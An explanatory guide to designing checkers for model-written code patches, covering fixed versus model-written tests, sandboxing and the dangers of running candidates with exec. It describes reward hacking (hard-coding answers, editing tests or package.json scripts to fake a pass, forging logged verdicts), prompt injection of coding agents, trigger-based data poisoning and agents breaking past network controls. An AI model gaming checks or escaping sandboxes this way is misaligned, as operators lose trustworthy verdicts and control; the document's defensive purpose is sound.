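# Checking model-written code safely: fixed acceptance checks, static checks and sandboxed tests

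## What an acceptance check decides and what can go wrong

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model work on a software project. It sends the model a task and some files, carries out the edits and commands the model returns, and repeats this until the model marks the task as finished. The result is usually a patch, which is a set of changes to a repository's files. A person or a program then decides whether to keep the patch. When a program decides, it is called the checker, the test or set of tests it applies is the acceptance check, and the patch is the candidate. The checker returns a pass, a fail, or "invalid" if the check could not run to completion.

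Checking model-written code can be risky because most checks run it. To test a function, a checker calls it, which executes instructions that a model wrote and perhaps no person has read. The machine running them may also hold passwords, other people's files and the checker itself.

In this section's running example, an agent must repair the Python function `median`, which should return the middle value of a list of numbers, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length. The acceptance check requires `median([3,1,2])` to return 2 and `median([4,1,3,2])` to return 2.5. The existing function sorts the list and always returns a single element, so it returns 2 for the first list and 3 for the second. It therefore passes half of the check before the agent changes anything.

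### The loop around the check

*SWE-Master* (2026), a study of how to train software agents, describes a typical procedure. The evaluator records the agent's changes as a diff, applies the diff to the original repository, and runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests reproduce the bug, so they fail before the repair and should pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests check that behaviour that already worked still works. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. In the example, the four-element list is the fail-to-pass test and the three-element list is the pass-to-pass test.

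In everyday development, a pass moves the patch forward, either to a human reviewer or straight into the main body of code (a merge). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) divides authority for this step so that the agent owns the proposed change, a separate controller runs the check, and a release controller lets the work proceed only after an admissible result. The agent's own claim of success is poor evidence. Jarmak cites an analysis by Mehta of 1,750 agent runs on 50 tasks, in which one of four models submitted an answer every time but solved 44 percent of the tasks. Jarmak treats the figure as a rough indication because it comes from a single author and a limited set of tasks, but even a rough figure of that size means that a submitted answer can't be assumed to be correct.

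After a fail, Jarmak would allow the agent another attempt only if something outside the model has supplied new evidence. Test output is the obvious candidate. In *ExecCritic* (2026), the agent that repairs the code sees the test results but not the tests' source code. For `median`, the output might report that the four-element list gave 3 where the check expected 2.5. The agent needs this information to repair the code honestly, but it could also use it to cheat with a patch that just prints 2.5.

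The verdict can also train the model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe an all-or-nothing reward as the standard recipe for training software agents. Write o₁ for the result of the first test, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and so on up to the last test, m. The reward is then the product

R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ,

which is 1 if the candidate passes everything and 0 otherwise. The unrepaired `median` earns 1 × 0 = 0. A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed would give it one half for no work at all, and this is close to one of the objections that Xu and colleagues raise against the raw pass rate: in most tasks the tests that already pass far outnumber the ones that matter. In their experiments, training on the all-or-nothing reward raised a model's first-attempt success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real Python projects, from 26.0 to 34.6 percent.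 The verdict had changed the model. A wrong pass at the merge lets in one bad patch, whereas a wrong pass in training strengthens whatever behaviour earned it.

Some runs break down before they produce a clear result, and the checker needs a rule for them in advance. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, count a crash, a timeout or a malformed answer from the environment that runs the candidate as a failure, because the candidate controls everything in that environment. Only a breakdown of the surrounding infrastructure makes an attempt invalid, and an invalid attempt never counts as a pass. By this rule, a `median` function that loops forever fails, and one that never ran because the test machine would not start gets no verdict. *ExecCritic* makes a similar distinction in training. A patch that makes a forbidden change to the tests earns a reward of zero, while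 a test run that went wrong for operational reasons neither rewards nor penalizes the model. A checker "fails closed" if it withholds a pass whenever it cannot get a clear result.

### What all code in one process shares

The simplest way to test the patched `median` is for the agent's program to load it and call it. The patched code then runs in the same process as the agent's program. A process is a running program together with the memory, open files and permissions that the operating system has assigned to it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces boundaries between processes but no comparable boundary between pieces of code within one process, so the patched code has access to the agent program's memory, open files and permissions.

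The Linux manual's *pthreads(7)* page lists what the threads of a process (strands of execution that run side by side) share, including global memory, open file descriptors, user and group IDs, the current directory and resource limits. A function that a program loads and calls runs in the caller's thread by default, so it shares at least as much with the program.

For the agent's process, the one that calls the model, this is a good deal:

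- Memory holds the conversation with the model and, if the check runs there too, the expected values 2 and 2.5 and the variable that will carry the verdict.
- Environment variables are strings of the form `name=value` that a program receives when it starts. Operators often put credentials there, such as the key that pays for calls to the model.
- Open files may include the log, the file of results and live network connections. The kernel checks permissions when a program opens a file, so code that finds the file already open needs no permission of its own.
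- User and group IDs, as the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page explains, are what the kernel consults to decide what a process may access. Whatever the operator's account may delete, the candidate may delete.

Running the candidate in a second process helps with only part of this. According to the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page, a child process has separate memory, and nothing it writes there affects the parent, so the candidate can't reach the verdict in the parent's memory. But the child starts with the same memory contents and copies of the parent's open file descriptors, and it runs as the same user. It also inherits a copy of the environment, including any credentials in it, as the Linux manual's *environ(7)* page notes. The operator has to remove each kind of access separately, and launching the tests as a separate command does not necessarily remove any of them.

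### Damage to the host and the false pass

Two things can go wrong when a checker runs a candidate, and much of the confusion about safe checking comes from treating them as one.

The candidate can damage the host, meaning the machine and operating system on which the check runs, or expose secrets stored there. In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) present 51 small test cases, each of which attempts one thing untrusted code might do on a Linux system, such as reading the environment variables, listing the root directory, changing who may access a file, contacting an outside server, filling the disk or shutting the machine down. When they ran the tests inside Dyff, a framework for assessing AI systems, most protections held, but they found environment variables that warranted further investigation. They also report anecdotally, without a count, that individual researchers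 run model-written code directly on personal laptops with few or no protections.

The other harm is a false pass, where the checker accepts a candidate that does not do the job. Nothing on the machine has to break for this to happen. A verdict covers only the behaviour that the check observed, so a patched `median` could pass by returning 2 and 2.5 for the two lists in the check without computing anything. A false pass can also be accidental. The model might confuse the median with the mean and write a function that adds up the numbers and divides by how many there are. That function passes the whole check, because the mean of 3, 1 and 2 is 2 and the mean of 4, 1, 3 and 2 is 2.5, the same as their medians. Only a further test, such as `median([1,2,9])`, would expose the error, since the median there is 2 and the mean is 4.

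A measure against one of these harms may do nothing about the other. For example, the program that grades SWE-bench (the benchmark family that includes SWE-bench Verified) applies each patch in a fresh container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, which protects the host from most accidents. But the program reads the verdict from the log of the test run. The candidate's code can write to that log, as Houlamy and colleagues point out, so it could still forge the verdict.

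A check can also protect the verdict but leave the machine exposed, as happened in their own system, SplitBench. There, a trusted component outside the container holds the expected answers and decides the verdict, so a candidate can't pass by forging a success message. In one of the tasks they adapted, however, this component used a number reported by the candidate to decide how much memory to allocate, and a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. Limits on the component's memory and time turn such an attempt into a failed test. Simpler measures also tend to protect either the verdict or the machine, but not both. Removing the model key from the environment protects the key but has no effect on the verdict. Keeping the expected values secret makes hard-coding more difficult, but the code can still delete files.

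### Faulty patches and manipulated patches

How much protection a checker needs also depends on how the harm comes about. A faulty patch does harm by mistake. For example, the new `median` might contain an endless loop, or the model might have added a clean-up step that deletes the wrong directory. A time limit and a read-only directory will stop most such errors. A manipulated patch is one that an outsider, or a model trying to pass the check, has shaped to do harm or obtain a false pass, so it may be designed to get round these safeguards. For manipulation, Houlamy and colleagues make the much harsher assumption that the agent knows everything about how the checker works except its hidden test data and the random numbers used to generate inputs, because published grading code may well have been in the model's training data.

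One source of manipulation is text that the model reads while it works. A model receives its instructions and its material in the same stream and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a sentence planted in a bug report can act as a command. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests (proposed changes) and comments on GitHub, the code-hosting site, for text that the site does not display but that an agent receives. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. When they replayed these offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them, and none succeeded once they had removed the hidden comments. Many of the attacks targeted the agent's own tools and tokens, which a checker of patches never sees. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*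 (2026) describes an attack that affects the patch itself, in which a tampered file of coding rules leads the agent to import a malicious package. The package can act as soon as anyone runs the code, including the checker.

An attacker can also act earlier, by poisoning a model's training data. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) further trained openly available code models on doctored examples, as an attacker could do before republishing a model as safe. The poisoned models wrote insecure code when the developer's own code followed a particular formatting style and behaved normally otherwise. They left out checks on input in up to 95 percent of triggered cases, while their scores on two standard programming benchmarks fell by less than 6 percent. The insecure code in these experiments would hurt later users of the software more than it would hurt a checker, but the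 result still matters for checking because it shows that a model can have planted behaviour that barely affects its scores on ordinary tests.

The remaining source of manipulated patches requires no attacker. Training rewards a passing score, and some ways of reaching one are shorter than solving the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses a workable definition for coding, in which the agent hard-codes an answer instead of computing it, or modifies the test files during the run. The `median` that recognises its two lists is an example of hard-coding. Houlamy and colleagues collect documented instances, of which the most telling comes from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written task, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Agents passed anyway, some of them by changing the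 tests. Agents sometimes go beyond gaming the score. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while searching for material related to their tasks. Those agents acted through their own tools rather than a submitted patch, but even an operator who trusts every document and every model supplier can no longer rule out manipulated patches.

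### Four ways to reach a verdict

The checker can load the patched `median` into the agent's own process and call it there. This is fast, but it gives the candidate access to anything in that process. The checker can instead use only static checks, such as parsing or type checking, without running the candidate. This avoids most of the danger of execution but does not generally establish that the function returns 2.5. A third option is to run the tests in a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses, system calls and resources the candidate can use, and accept the test result produced inside it. Finally, the checker can use the sandbox only to call `median` on the two lists, and have a trusted judge outside compare the answers with 2 and 2.5 and decide whether to accept the candidate. Only the judge has access to those expected values.

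## Fixed checks or checks taken from model output

Each of these methods needs a condition to test. For `median`, the operator can write the two lists and their expected answers before the model starts work. The operator can also let the model supply the condition with the patch, as an expression such as `median([3,1,2]) == 2`, a shell command for the checker to run, or a file of tests.

### The case for letting the model write the check

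Many tasks come without a test. Jarmak says that architecture proposals, interface critiques and underspecified changes in behaviour may have no executable test. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) point out in *TestSuiteBench* that entirely new software also lacks tests at first, because it exists only as a description in ordinary language. An operator who required a stored test for every task would have to write a great many tests or turn away much of the work.

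*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives an example of the alternative. Its instructions tell a reviewing model to choose its own probes, run the finished work the way a user would, and rely only on the output it observes. For documentation or plain data, where there is nothing to run, the model compares the content with the specification. If it can't run the decisive check, it must report the item as unverified. The instructions also warn that a passing test suite may have tested only a proxy, something easier than what the user asked for.

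That warning applies to many fixed tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) ran strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, and the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78 percent). The original tests came from the developers' own pull requests. Each was meant to confirm one particular fix, so it could miss errors in other patches that the developers had no reason to anticipate.

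A model can sometimes find such gaps. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write code and another to write tests that break it. One exercise, `threeSum`, is to find the distinct triples in a list that add up to zero. One candidate solution passed the human-written tests but mishandled duplicates. The test-writing model exposed the mistake by learning to try lists full of repeated numbers, such as [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1]. A model asked for more `median` cases might likewise have proposed [1, 2, 9], the list that exposes code that returns the mean instead.

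### The case for fixing the check in advance

In its most direct form, a model-supplied check looks like this:

```python
condition = reply["check"]       # text written by the model
verdict = "pass" if eval(condition) else "fail"
```

Python's `eval` runs a piece of text as an expression. If the model sends `median([4,1,3,2]) == 2.5`, the check can reject a faulty function, but if it sends `True`, every candidate passes, including the unrepaired function. The model can also send a less obviously useless condition without meaning to cheat. For example, `median([5]) == 5` looks like a test, but the old function already satisfies it.

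`eval` also runs text that should only describe a condition as code, with the access of the process that called it. Even if an operator runs the patch in a sandbox, evaluating the check outside it leaves a second way in. Running a shell command taken from the model's reply has the same defect.

Tests written in good faith can also miss errors, for a different reason. A model that confuses the median with the mean will probably write a test that expects `median([1,2,9])` to return 4. Its wrong function then passes a test that a correct function would fail. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that tests written by the process that wrote the code inherit that process's assumptions about what the code should do. The argument does not apply to tools that use an independent standard. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program unusual inputs and checks for crashes, which do not depend on what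 the model expected.

A fixed check removes the model from the writing of the condition. It is a function that the operator writes and stores before the model runs. Its input is the candidate, as a string of bytes, and its output is one of three verdicts:

C: bytes → {pass, fail, invalid}

For `median`, it could look like this:

```python
CASES = [([3, 1, 2], 2), ([4, 1, 3, 2], 2.5)]

def check_median(candidate: bytes) -> str:
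    for numbers, expected in CASES:
        run = call_in_sandbox(candidate, "median", numbers)
        if run.infrastructure_error:
            return "invalid"
        if run.crashed or run.timed_out or run.value != expected:
            return "fail"
    return "pass"
```

Here `call_in_sandbox` stands for whatever runs the candidate in isolation and returns a plain number. The candidate affects that number, but the lists, the expected values and the comparison stay the same whatever the model writes. The word `True` in the model's reply is just part of the file under test.

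Because the input is defined as bytes, a verdict applies only to those exact bytes, and any later edit creates a new candidate that needs a new verdict. Jarmak recommends this rule because a verdict recorded under a branch name can end up attached to unchecked code.

A fixed check can still be poor, and this one will accept the mean until the operator adds a third list. The operator should at least confirm that a known-good patch passes and an empty one fails.

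### How well model-written tests separate right from wrong

Whether an operator can rely on fixed checks alone, or on model-written checks alone, depends a good deal on the quality of the model-written ones. Completely empty tests seem to be rare when models aren't rewarded for writing them. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests from one Qwen model and found an assertion that is always true in 166 of them. Another 7.2 percent had no assertion and could fail only if the code crashed. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared tests in open-source projects and found that agents' assertions were only somewhat weaker than people's, a smaller gap than expected.

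When Wang and colleagues rewarded their test-writing model only for producing valid tests, it learned to write trivial ones. They argue that a single model that writes both code and tests, and can see the code while testing it, will earn easy rewards by writing tests its own code will pass. They did not measure this effect, because they designed their comparison to prevent it. Their remedy, training two models with opposing rewards, did slightly better than training on human-written tests. For the smallest model, the average score on three coding benchmarks was 56.95 percent, against 56.23 percent with human-written tests. They tried the method only on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

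More often the tests are real but let wrong code through or turn correct code away. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured both errors. They had coding agents write tests for 619 software issues and ran the tests against 82,579 patches that other agent runs had produced, of which 27,749 were correct by the official tests. Their strictest measure counts a task only if the agent's tests reproduce the bug, accept the developers' own fix, accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. The four models that scored highest on it did as follows, in percent:

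| Model | Reproduces the bug and accepts the developers' fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Everything right on a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29 | 88.57 | 50.20 | 9.21 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11 | 83.74 | 62.19 | 7.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17 | 85.91 | 66.76 | 7.11 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12 | 80.24 | 40.64 | 5.98 |

The last column makes the results look worse than they are, because Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose bugs were consistently easy to reproduce, and one wrong judgement among about 130 patches is enough to fail a task. The middle columns are a better guide to how the tests would perform in a checker. If half of 100 patches were correct, GPT-5.6-sol's tests, at their average rates, would accept about 25 of the correct patches and up to 6 of the wrong ones. That's much better than accepting every patch, but nearly a fifth of the accepted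 patches could be wrong, and half of the correct patches would be rejected.

One of their cases shows how a reasonable-looking test can be both too lenient and too strict. The web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test reproduced the bug and accepted the developers' fix. But it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and it required an error for an empty setting, which they don't. The issue mentioned neither point, so some of the measured mistakes are disagreements with the official tests about unspecified behavior, which is a problem for fixed checks too.

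Egashira and colleagues gave agents only a specification for each of 165 applications and asked them to write a complete test suite. They then ran each suite against deliberately faulty versions of the application, an average of 74 per application, each breaking a single requirement. The best agent used Claude Opus 5. Of its tests, 96.1 percent passed on the correct program, but its suites caught only 55.5 percent of the faults. Implementations that the same model wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8 percent of the reference tests. In one example, a command had to accept several file paths, but GPT-5.6 Sol's suite tested it with only one, so a version that ignored the second path passed. The catch rate is lower than in Lu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because an issue report directs the tester to one fault, while here a fault could break any requirement in a long specification.

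Writing more tests doesn't seem to help agents solve more issues. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created test files in 2.4 percent of its attempts and solved 71.8 percent of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. A comparison between different models proves little by itself, but when Chen and colleagues told four models to write more tests or fewer, the number of solved issues changed by at most 13 out of 500, with no statistically significant difference. The test files contained more statements that print a value than assertions that check one, which suggests that agents use them largely to see what the code does.

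### Letting the model choose without letting it decide

An operator can let the model influence which check runs without letting it decide whether the code passes. The most restrictive way is a closed list. The operator stores several checks under names such as `median` and `parser`, the model outputs one name, and the checker rejects any name that is not on the list. The checker uses the name only to look up the stored check and never runs the name as code.

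Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes such a system, in which the agent has a tool for verifying its work but isn't told what the tool does. The contents of the repository determine which stored verifiers run. A `pom.xml` file in the root directory, for instance, automatically starts the verifier for Maven, a Java build tool. The system also runs all the relevant verifiers before it opens a pull request, whether or not the agent called them. *Building to the Test* (2026) gives its agents a helper called `wild-test`, which returns only each test's name and whether it passed. The agents can't read the helper's source.

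A model that chooses from a fixed list of checks can still pick the easiest one. The operator should therefore set the checks each task must pass for acceptance, and treat the model's choice only as a request for feedback. An agent could also avoid a check if the project's files determine which checks run. For example, if the checker looked for `pom.xml` only after the agent had finished, the agent could disable the Maven verifier by deleting that file.

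In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) describe a research assistant for scientific groups that includes a tool for writing code. The harness, the program around the model, fixes the check for each language, so the model has no choice. It runs Python in a sandbox, compiles C++, and parses and lints R (linting is an automated search for suspicious patterns). They do not ask the model whether a piece of code needs the sandbox because, they argue, it has an incentive to give whichever answer is easiest for it. Each result is labelled "executed", "compiled" or "linted", so a scientist who receives R code knows it has never run. "Executed" means only that the code ran without an error, and such code can still do the wrong thing, such as plot the wrong column.

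The MuninAI agent gets at most three attempts to repair its code, and fewer if the same error comes back. This repair loop never uses model-written tests. Fischer and colleagues expect that an agent that writes its own tests would end up weakening them to pass, so the tests come from the specification or from a separate generation step. This is a design argument, not a measurement. The trivial tests in *Code-A1* lend it some support, but they appeared over many steps of training, and an agent with three attempts and no training has much less opportunity to drift toward weaker tests.

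The model can also supply parameters, if the checker parses them as plain data and limits their type and size. For `median`, the model might propose a list of up to 100 numbers, and the checker could compute the expected answer with the `median` function in Python's standard library. Wang and colleagues do something similar in training: they run each proposed function call on a known correct solution and, if the model predicted the wrong answer, replace it with the right one. This requires an existing correct solution, which is common in training and in rewrites of existing code but rare in repairs. Safety also depends on what the parameter controls. An extra input can only make the check harder to pass, but if the model can set the tolerance for rounding errors high enough, every answer will pass.

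In the loosest arrangement, the model writes whole tests, and their results count as extra evidence. These tests are untrusted code, so they should run in a sandbox, preferably in a separate run where they can't interfere with the fixed check. The fixed check must still pass before the checker accepts anything. Jarmak follows this rule in her benchmarks, where additional judges may flag a suspicious run but can't override the fixed verifier's result.

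When a patch passes the fixed check but fails a model-written test, sending it to a person or returning the failure to the agent as a hint makes more sense than rejecting it automatically. Only half of the correct patches passed the tests from GPT-5.6-sol, so automatic rejection would have discarded the other half. Hints can help even when many of the tests are bad. In *REAgent* (2026), on average between 23 and 46 percent of the generated tests were correct, compared with 13 percent for a plain baseline, and the paper argues that such imperfect tests still improve repairs.

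A repair loop loses most of its benefit when too many of its alarms are false. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models work through chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous one. The agents submitted their work once their own tests passed, though those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. When models reviewed finished implementations, they were right 53 percent of the time. Telling an agent only that outside verification had failed, and giving it one chance to repair the code, raised the share of completed chains by 1 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of feedback without the names. Cuadron and Gupta then rejected some correct submissions at random. Rejecting one in ten lowered completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half erased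 most of the gain. A model-written test suite that rejects half of the correct patches may have a similar effect, though the two experiments are too different for more than a rough comparison.

A model can also look for problems that the fixed tests don't cover. At Spotify, a second model acts as a judge, comparing the patch with the original request after the verifiers have finished. It vetoes about a quarter of the sessions, and the agent corrects itself in about half of those. The most common reason for a veto is that the agent went beyond the request. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge systematically, so the share of justified vetoes is unknown. But the judge can only block patches that have already passed the verifiers, so its mistakes can waste time but can't let through a patch that the verifiers rejected.

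### Fixed commands with editable contents

An operator can write down a command in advance and still not control what it does. Suppose the stored check for a TypeScript project is `npm run typecheck`. The program npm, a package manager for JavaScript, looks up the word `typecheck` in the repository's `package.json` file and runs whatever text it finds there:

```json
"scripts": { "typecheck": "tsc --noEmit" }
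```

`tsc` is the TypeScript compiler, and the option makes it check the types without producing output files. The agent can often edit `package.json`, sometimes for good reason, because the file also lists the packages the project needs. If a patch replaces the text after `typecheck` with a command that does nothing and exits successfully, the checker will run the same three-word command as before and record a pass.

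Vercel's *Verification Contract*, a tutorial on building coding agents, includes code that reads `package.json` from the agent's sandbox and lists commands such as `npm run typecheck` and `npm test`. The list goes into the agent's prompt so that the agent checks its work with commands the project has. This is sensible for an agent testing its own work, but risky if someone reuses the code to decide acceptance. If the file is missing or unreadable, the list is empty and no command runs, so a checker that looks only for failures would accept the work untested.

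Build and test tools outside JavaScript also read instructions from project files. Maven reads `pom.xml`, `make test` runs whatever the project's `Makefile` specifies, and many test runners read a configuration file from the directory they test.

The first remedy is to store the program and its arguments as a list, without going through the repository's own shortcuts:

```python
TYPECHECK = ["/opt/checker/bin/tsc", "--noEmit", "--project", "tsconfig.json"]
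```

The full path ensures that the checker runs the operator's copy of `tsc` and not a program of the same name that the candidate has put on the search path. The list also makes a shell unnecessary. A shell interprets a command as text, in which a semicolon, for example, ends one command and begins another. If the operator pastes a file name from the patch into that text, a carefully chosen name can add another command. With a list, the operating system passes each item to the program unchanged. A file name that begins with a hyphen could still be read as an option, so the checker should supply file names as full paths.

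The compiler still reads `tsconfig.json`, which determines which files it checks and how strictly, so this file has to come from the operator's copy. The safest procedure is to start from a clean copy of the original repository and bring over only the files the task allows the patch to change. Restoring a few known configuration files afterwards is less safe, because a patch might add a new one that takes precedence over them. Patches that alter test files raise a similar problem.

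The checker should also confirm that the command actually checked something. Jarmak notes that a test runner can report success after finding no tests, and recommends checking for the expected number of tests.

Sometimes the agent's task requires changing the configuration. In *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark in which agents replace vulnerable packages, a correct patch has to edit `package.json` or its equivalent. The benchmark keeps the edited files but runs its own sequence of checks, regardless of what the agent reports. In one JavaScript task, the strict installation command `npm ci` must accept the edited files, a new scan must no longer find the vulnerability, and the 139 tests that passed before must pass again. However, some projects' build checks still run a script from the repository. A stricter checker could take the list of packages from the candidate and the `scripts` entries from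 the operator's copy. It would still need to install the packages in a sandbox, because npm can run scripts that come with them.

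## Running the code inside the agent's process

A checker can test the patched `median` with four lines of Python:

```python
namespace = {}
exec(candidate_source, namespace)      # run the text of the patch as a program
median = namespace["median"]
passed = median([3, 1, 2]) == 2 and median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

`exec` can run a whole program, unlike `eval`, which handles single expressions. The candidate runs in the agent's process, and its result is available to the checker as soon as the function returns.

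### What this saves

Guidance's *Example*, a tutorial for a library that steers the output of language models, runs model-written code inside the agent's process. A small model writes functions for HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests that OpenAI published in 2021. A helper of about twenty lines loads the problem's test function and the model's function with separate `exec` calls, then calls the test function on the model's function. Later the tutorial takes examples from a problem's description (such as a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 having an area of 6), runs them, and writes the expected and actual values into the model's text so that the model can try again, up to three times.

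Running the code inside the agent's process requires no second process and no format for sending results between processes. This matters more when the return value is complicated, such as a table or a web of linked objects, because the checker can inspect it directly. If the checker were in another process, the value would first have to be converted to bytes and rebuilt. The checker also gets the complete error, including the line that caused it.

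Running the code inside the agent's process saves time, but often only a little. Starting a new Python process typically takes a few hundredths of a second. At 0.02 seconds each, the starts for a million verdicts in a training run would take about five and a half hours of processor time, which is worth saving. The saving would make little difference to an agent that waits several seconds for every reply from its model. Even much more strongly isolated environments can start quickly. According to *Python code executors*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for its agent library smolagents, one commercial service's virtual machines wake from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds.

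This approach is reasonable for someone trying a small, well-known model on textbook problems, on a machine that holds nothing valuable. The most likely bad outcome is having to restart the notebook. The tutorial opens with a warning that it runs generated code without any checks.

### What `exec` and `import` do

`exec` works in three steps:

1. Python parses the text and compiles it to bytecode, the instructions that its interpreter carries out. A syntax error stops the process here, before any of the candidate has run.
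2. Python looks in the dictionary it received for an entry called `__builtins__`, which holds standard functions such as `open` and `len`. If the entry is missing, Python adds the full set. The empty `namespace` above therefore restricts nothing.
3. The interpreter runs the top-level statements in order. A `def` statement creates a function without running its body, but any other top-level statement takes effect at once.

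The candidate can run arbitrary code before the checker looks up `median` and makes the two test calls.

`import` looks safer, but it also runs code. Python first checks its table of loaded modules. If the module is not there, Python finds the file, creates an empty module, enters it in the table and runs the file from top to bottom. Even `from stats import median` runs the whole of `stats.py`. If the model left a demonstration at the bottom of that file that overwrites `results.csv`, importing `median` will run it. Putting such lines under `if __name__ == "__main__":` stops them from running on import, but whoever writes the file has to remember to do this.

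The table of loaded modules causes a separate problem in a repair loop. When the agent submits a second version of `stats.py` and the checker imports it again in the same process, Python finds the name in the table and returns the first version. The checker then evaluates code the agent has already replaced. The checker can force a reload, but other modules may still hold references to functions from the first version.

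### Ordinary faults in a shared process

Here is a candidate with an honest mistake. It sorts the list and removes the smallest and largest numbers until one is left:

```python
def median(numbers):
    numbers = sorted(numbers)
    while len(numbers) != 1:
        numbers = numbers[1:-1]
    return numbers[0]
```

For `[3, 1, 2]` this returns 2. For `[4, 1, 3, 2]` the list shrinks from four numbers to two, then to none, and the code keeps running forever on the empty list. Because the code runs inside the agent's process, the agent is stuck too and can't detect the delay.

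A process can set an alarm to interrupt itself. *Sandboxing Python* (Stinner, 2012) describes one with a default of five seconds in pysandbox, a restricted environment built by the Python developer Victor Stinner. Such an alarm would interrupt the loop above, because Python responds to alarms between bytecode instructions. It can't interrupt a long calculation inside a single C function, such as raising a number to an enormous power, so Stinner eventually removed it. A candidate that catches every error and tries again may also catch the error the alarm raises and keep running.

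Exit calls are also a problem because they can end the agent. If the model wrote `stats.py` as a script ending with `sys.exit(0)`, that call raises `SystemExit`, which the usual `except Exception` does not catch. Guidance's helper uses `except Exception`, so in an ordinary program the call would end the agent with status 0, which conventionally signals success. A checker can catch `SystemExit` by name, but the standard library also has an exit function that raises no exception.

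Bad design alone can exhaust memory. For example, a candidate might sort numbers by listing every possible ordering of them. Four numbers have only 24 orderings, so the candidate passes the check easily, but a further test with twelve numbers produces 479,001,600 orderings, which would take more than 60 gigabytes to store. Sometimes Python reports the shortage as an error that the checker can handle. But Linux often lets processes reserve more memory than is available, then kills a process when memory runs out. If the check runs in the agent's process, the conversation with the model is lost too.

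Some faults don't stop the program but make the checker's result wrong. Suppose the checker keeps its two test lists in memory and passes them directly to each candidate. The first candidate calls `numbers.sort()`, which sorts the list in place, and fails for some other reason. The stored lists are now `[1, 2, 3]` and `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. If the next candidate doesn't sort at all, it still passes both tests because the lists are already sorted.

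A changed module has a similar effect. To repair every caller at once, a model might add the line `statistics.median = median`, which replaces the standard library's function throughout the process. A checker that uses the standard function to compute the expected answers for extra lists would then compare the candidate with itself. The version that confuses the median with the mean would pass on `[1, 2, 9]`, because the expected and actual answers would both be 4.

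### Hostile code and the fixed check

A manipulated patch can deliberately use the same access to steal credentials, or to change the verdict or the function that computes it. Hugging Face's *smolagents documentation* also lists abuse of cloud resources and paid services as possible damage. In an agent's process, the candidate may also have access to the agent's tools, including any that publish code or send messages. Direct access to returned objects also exposes the checker, because an object can carry its own comparison code, which the checker runs when it tests for equality. Accepting only plain numbers removes that particular risk.

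Fixing the check in advance does not help if the check calls `exec`, because the candidate program is then running code and no longer just data. Guidance's helper applies tests that the makers of HumanEval wrote, so the model does not write the condition. But the helper puts the tests and the model's program in the same dictionary and loads the program after the tests. A second function in the program that happened to be named `check` would replace the test of that name. The tutorial largely avoids this because it stops the model at the first unindented line, which leaves room for only one function. Someone who reuses the helper to judge complete files loses that protection.

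### Forbidding parts of the language

Many programmers have tried to keep `exec` but remove Python's dangerous parts. The simplest method is to restrict the built-in functions. *sandbox.py*, a small script on Hugging Face for testing model-written code, replaces `open`, `eval` and nine other functions with versions that only raise an error, and allows imports from only nine modules, such as `math` and `re`. Its list of built-ins also leaves out an internal function that Python needs to define classes, so even a correct patch would fail if it contained a class.

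Another method is a syntax allow-list, where the checker parses the candidate and rejects any construct that isn't on the list. If the list permits only numbers, brackets and the four arithmetic operations, very little can go wrong. A `median` function also needs at least a function definition, indexing and calls to `sorted` and `len`. A list that permits those but forbids attributes (anything after a dot) would still reject `numbers.sort()` and `statistics.median(numbers)`, though both are good Python.

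Python once included a general solution called restricted execution. According to the Python documentation's *Restricted Execution* chapter, trusted code could create a "padded cell" for untrusted code and control what the functions inside it did. It could supply an `open` that read files but refused to write them. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used this mode to run small programs from web pages. The `rexec` module ran the code, and `Bastion` limited access to individual objects. Python 2.3 disabled both modules in 2003 because of known security holes that the developers could not readily fix. Even when it worked, `rexec` did not prevent excessive use of memory or processor time, according to the Python documentation's *rexec* page. Untrusted code could also end the whole program, because it could raise `SystemExit` even with `sys.exit` removed.

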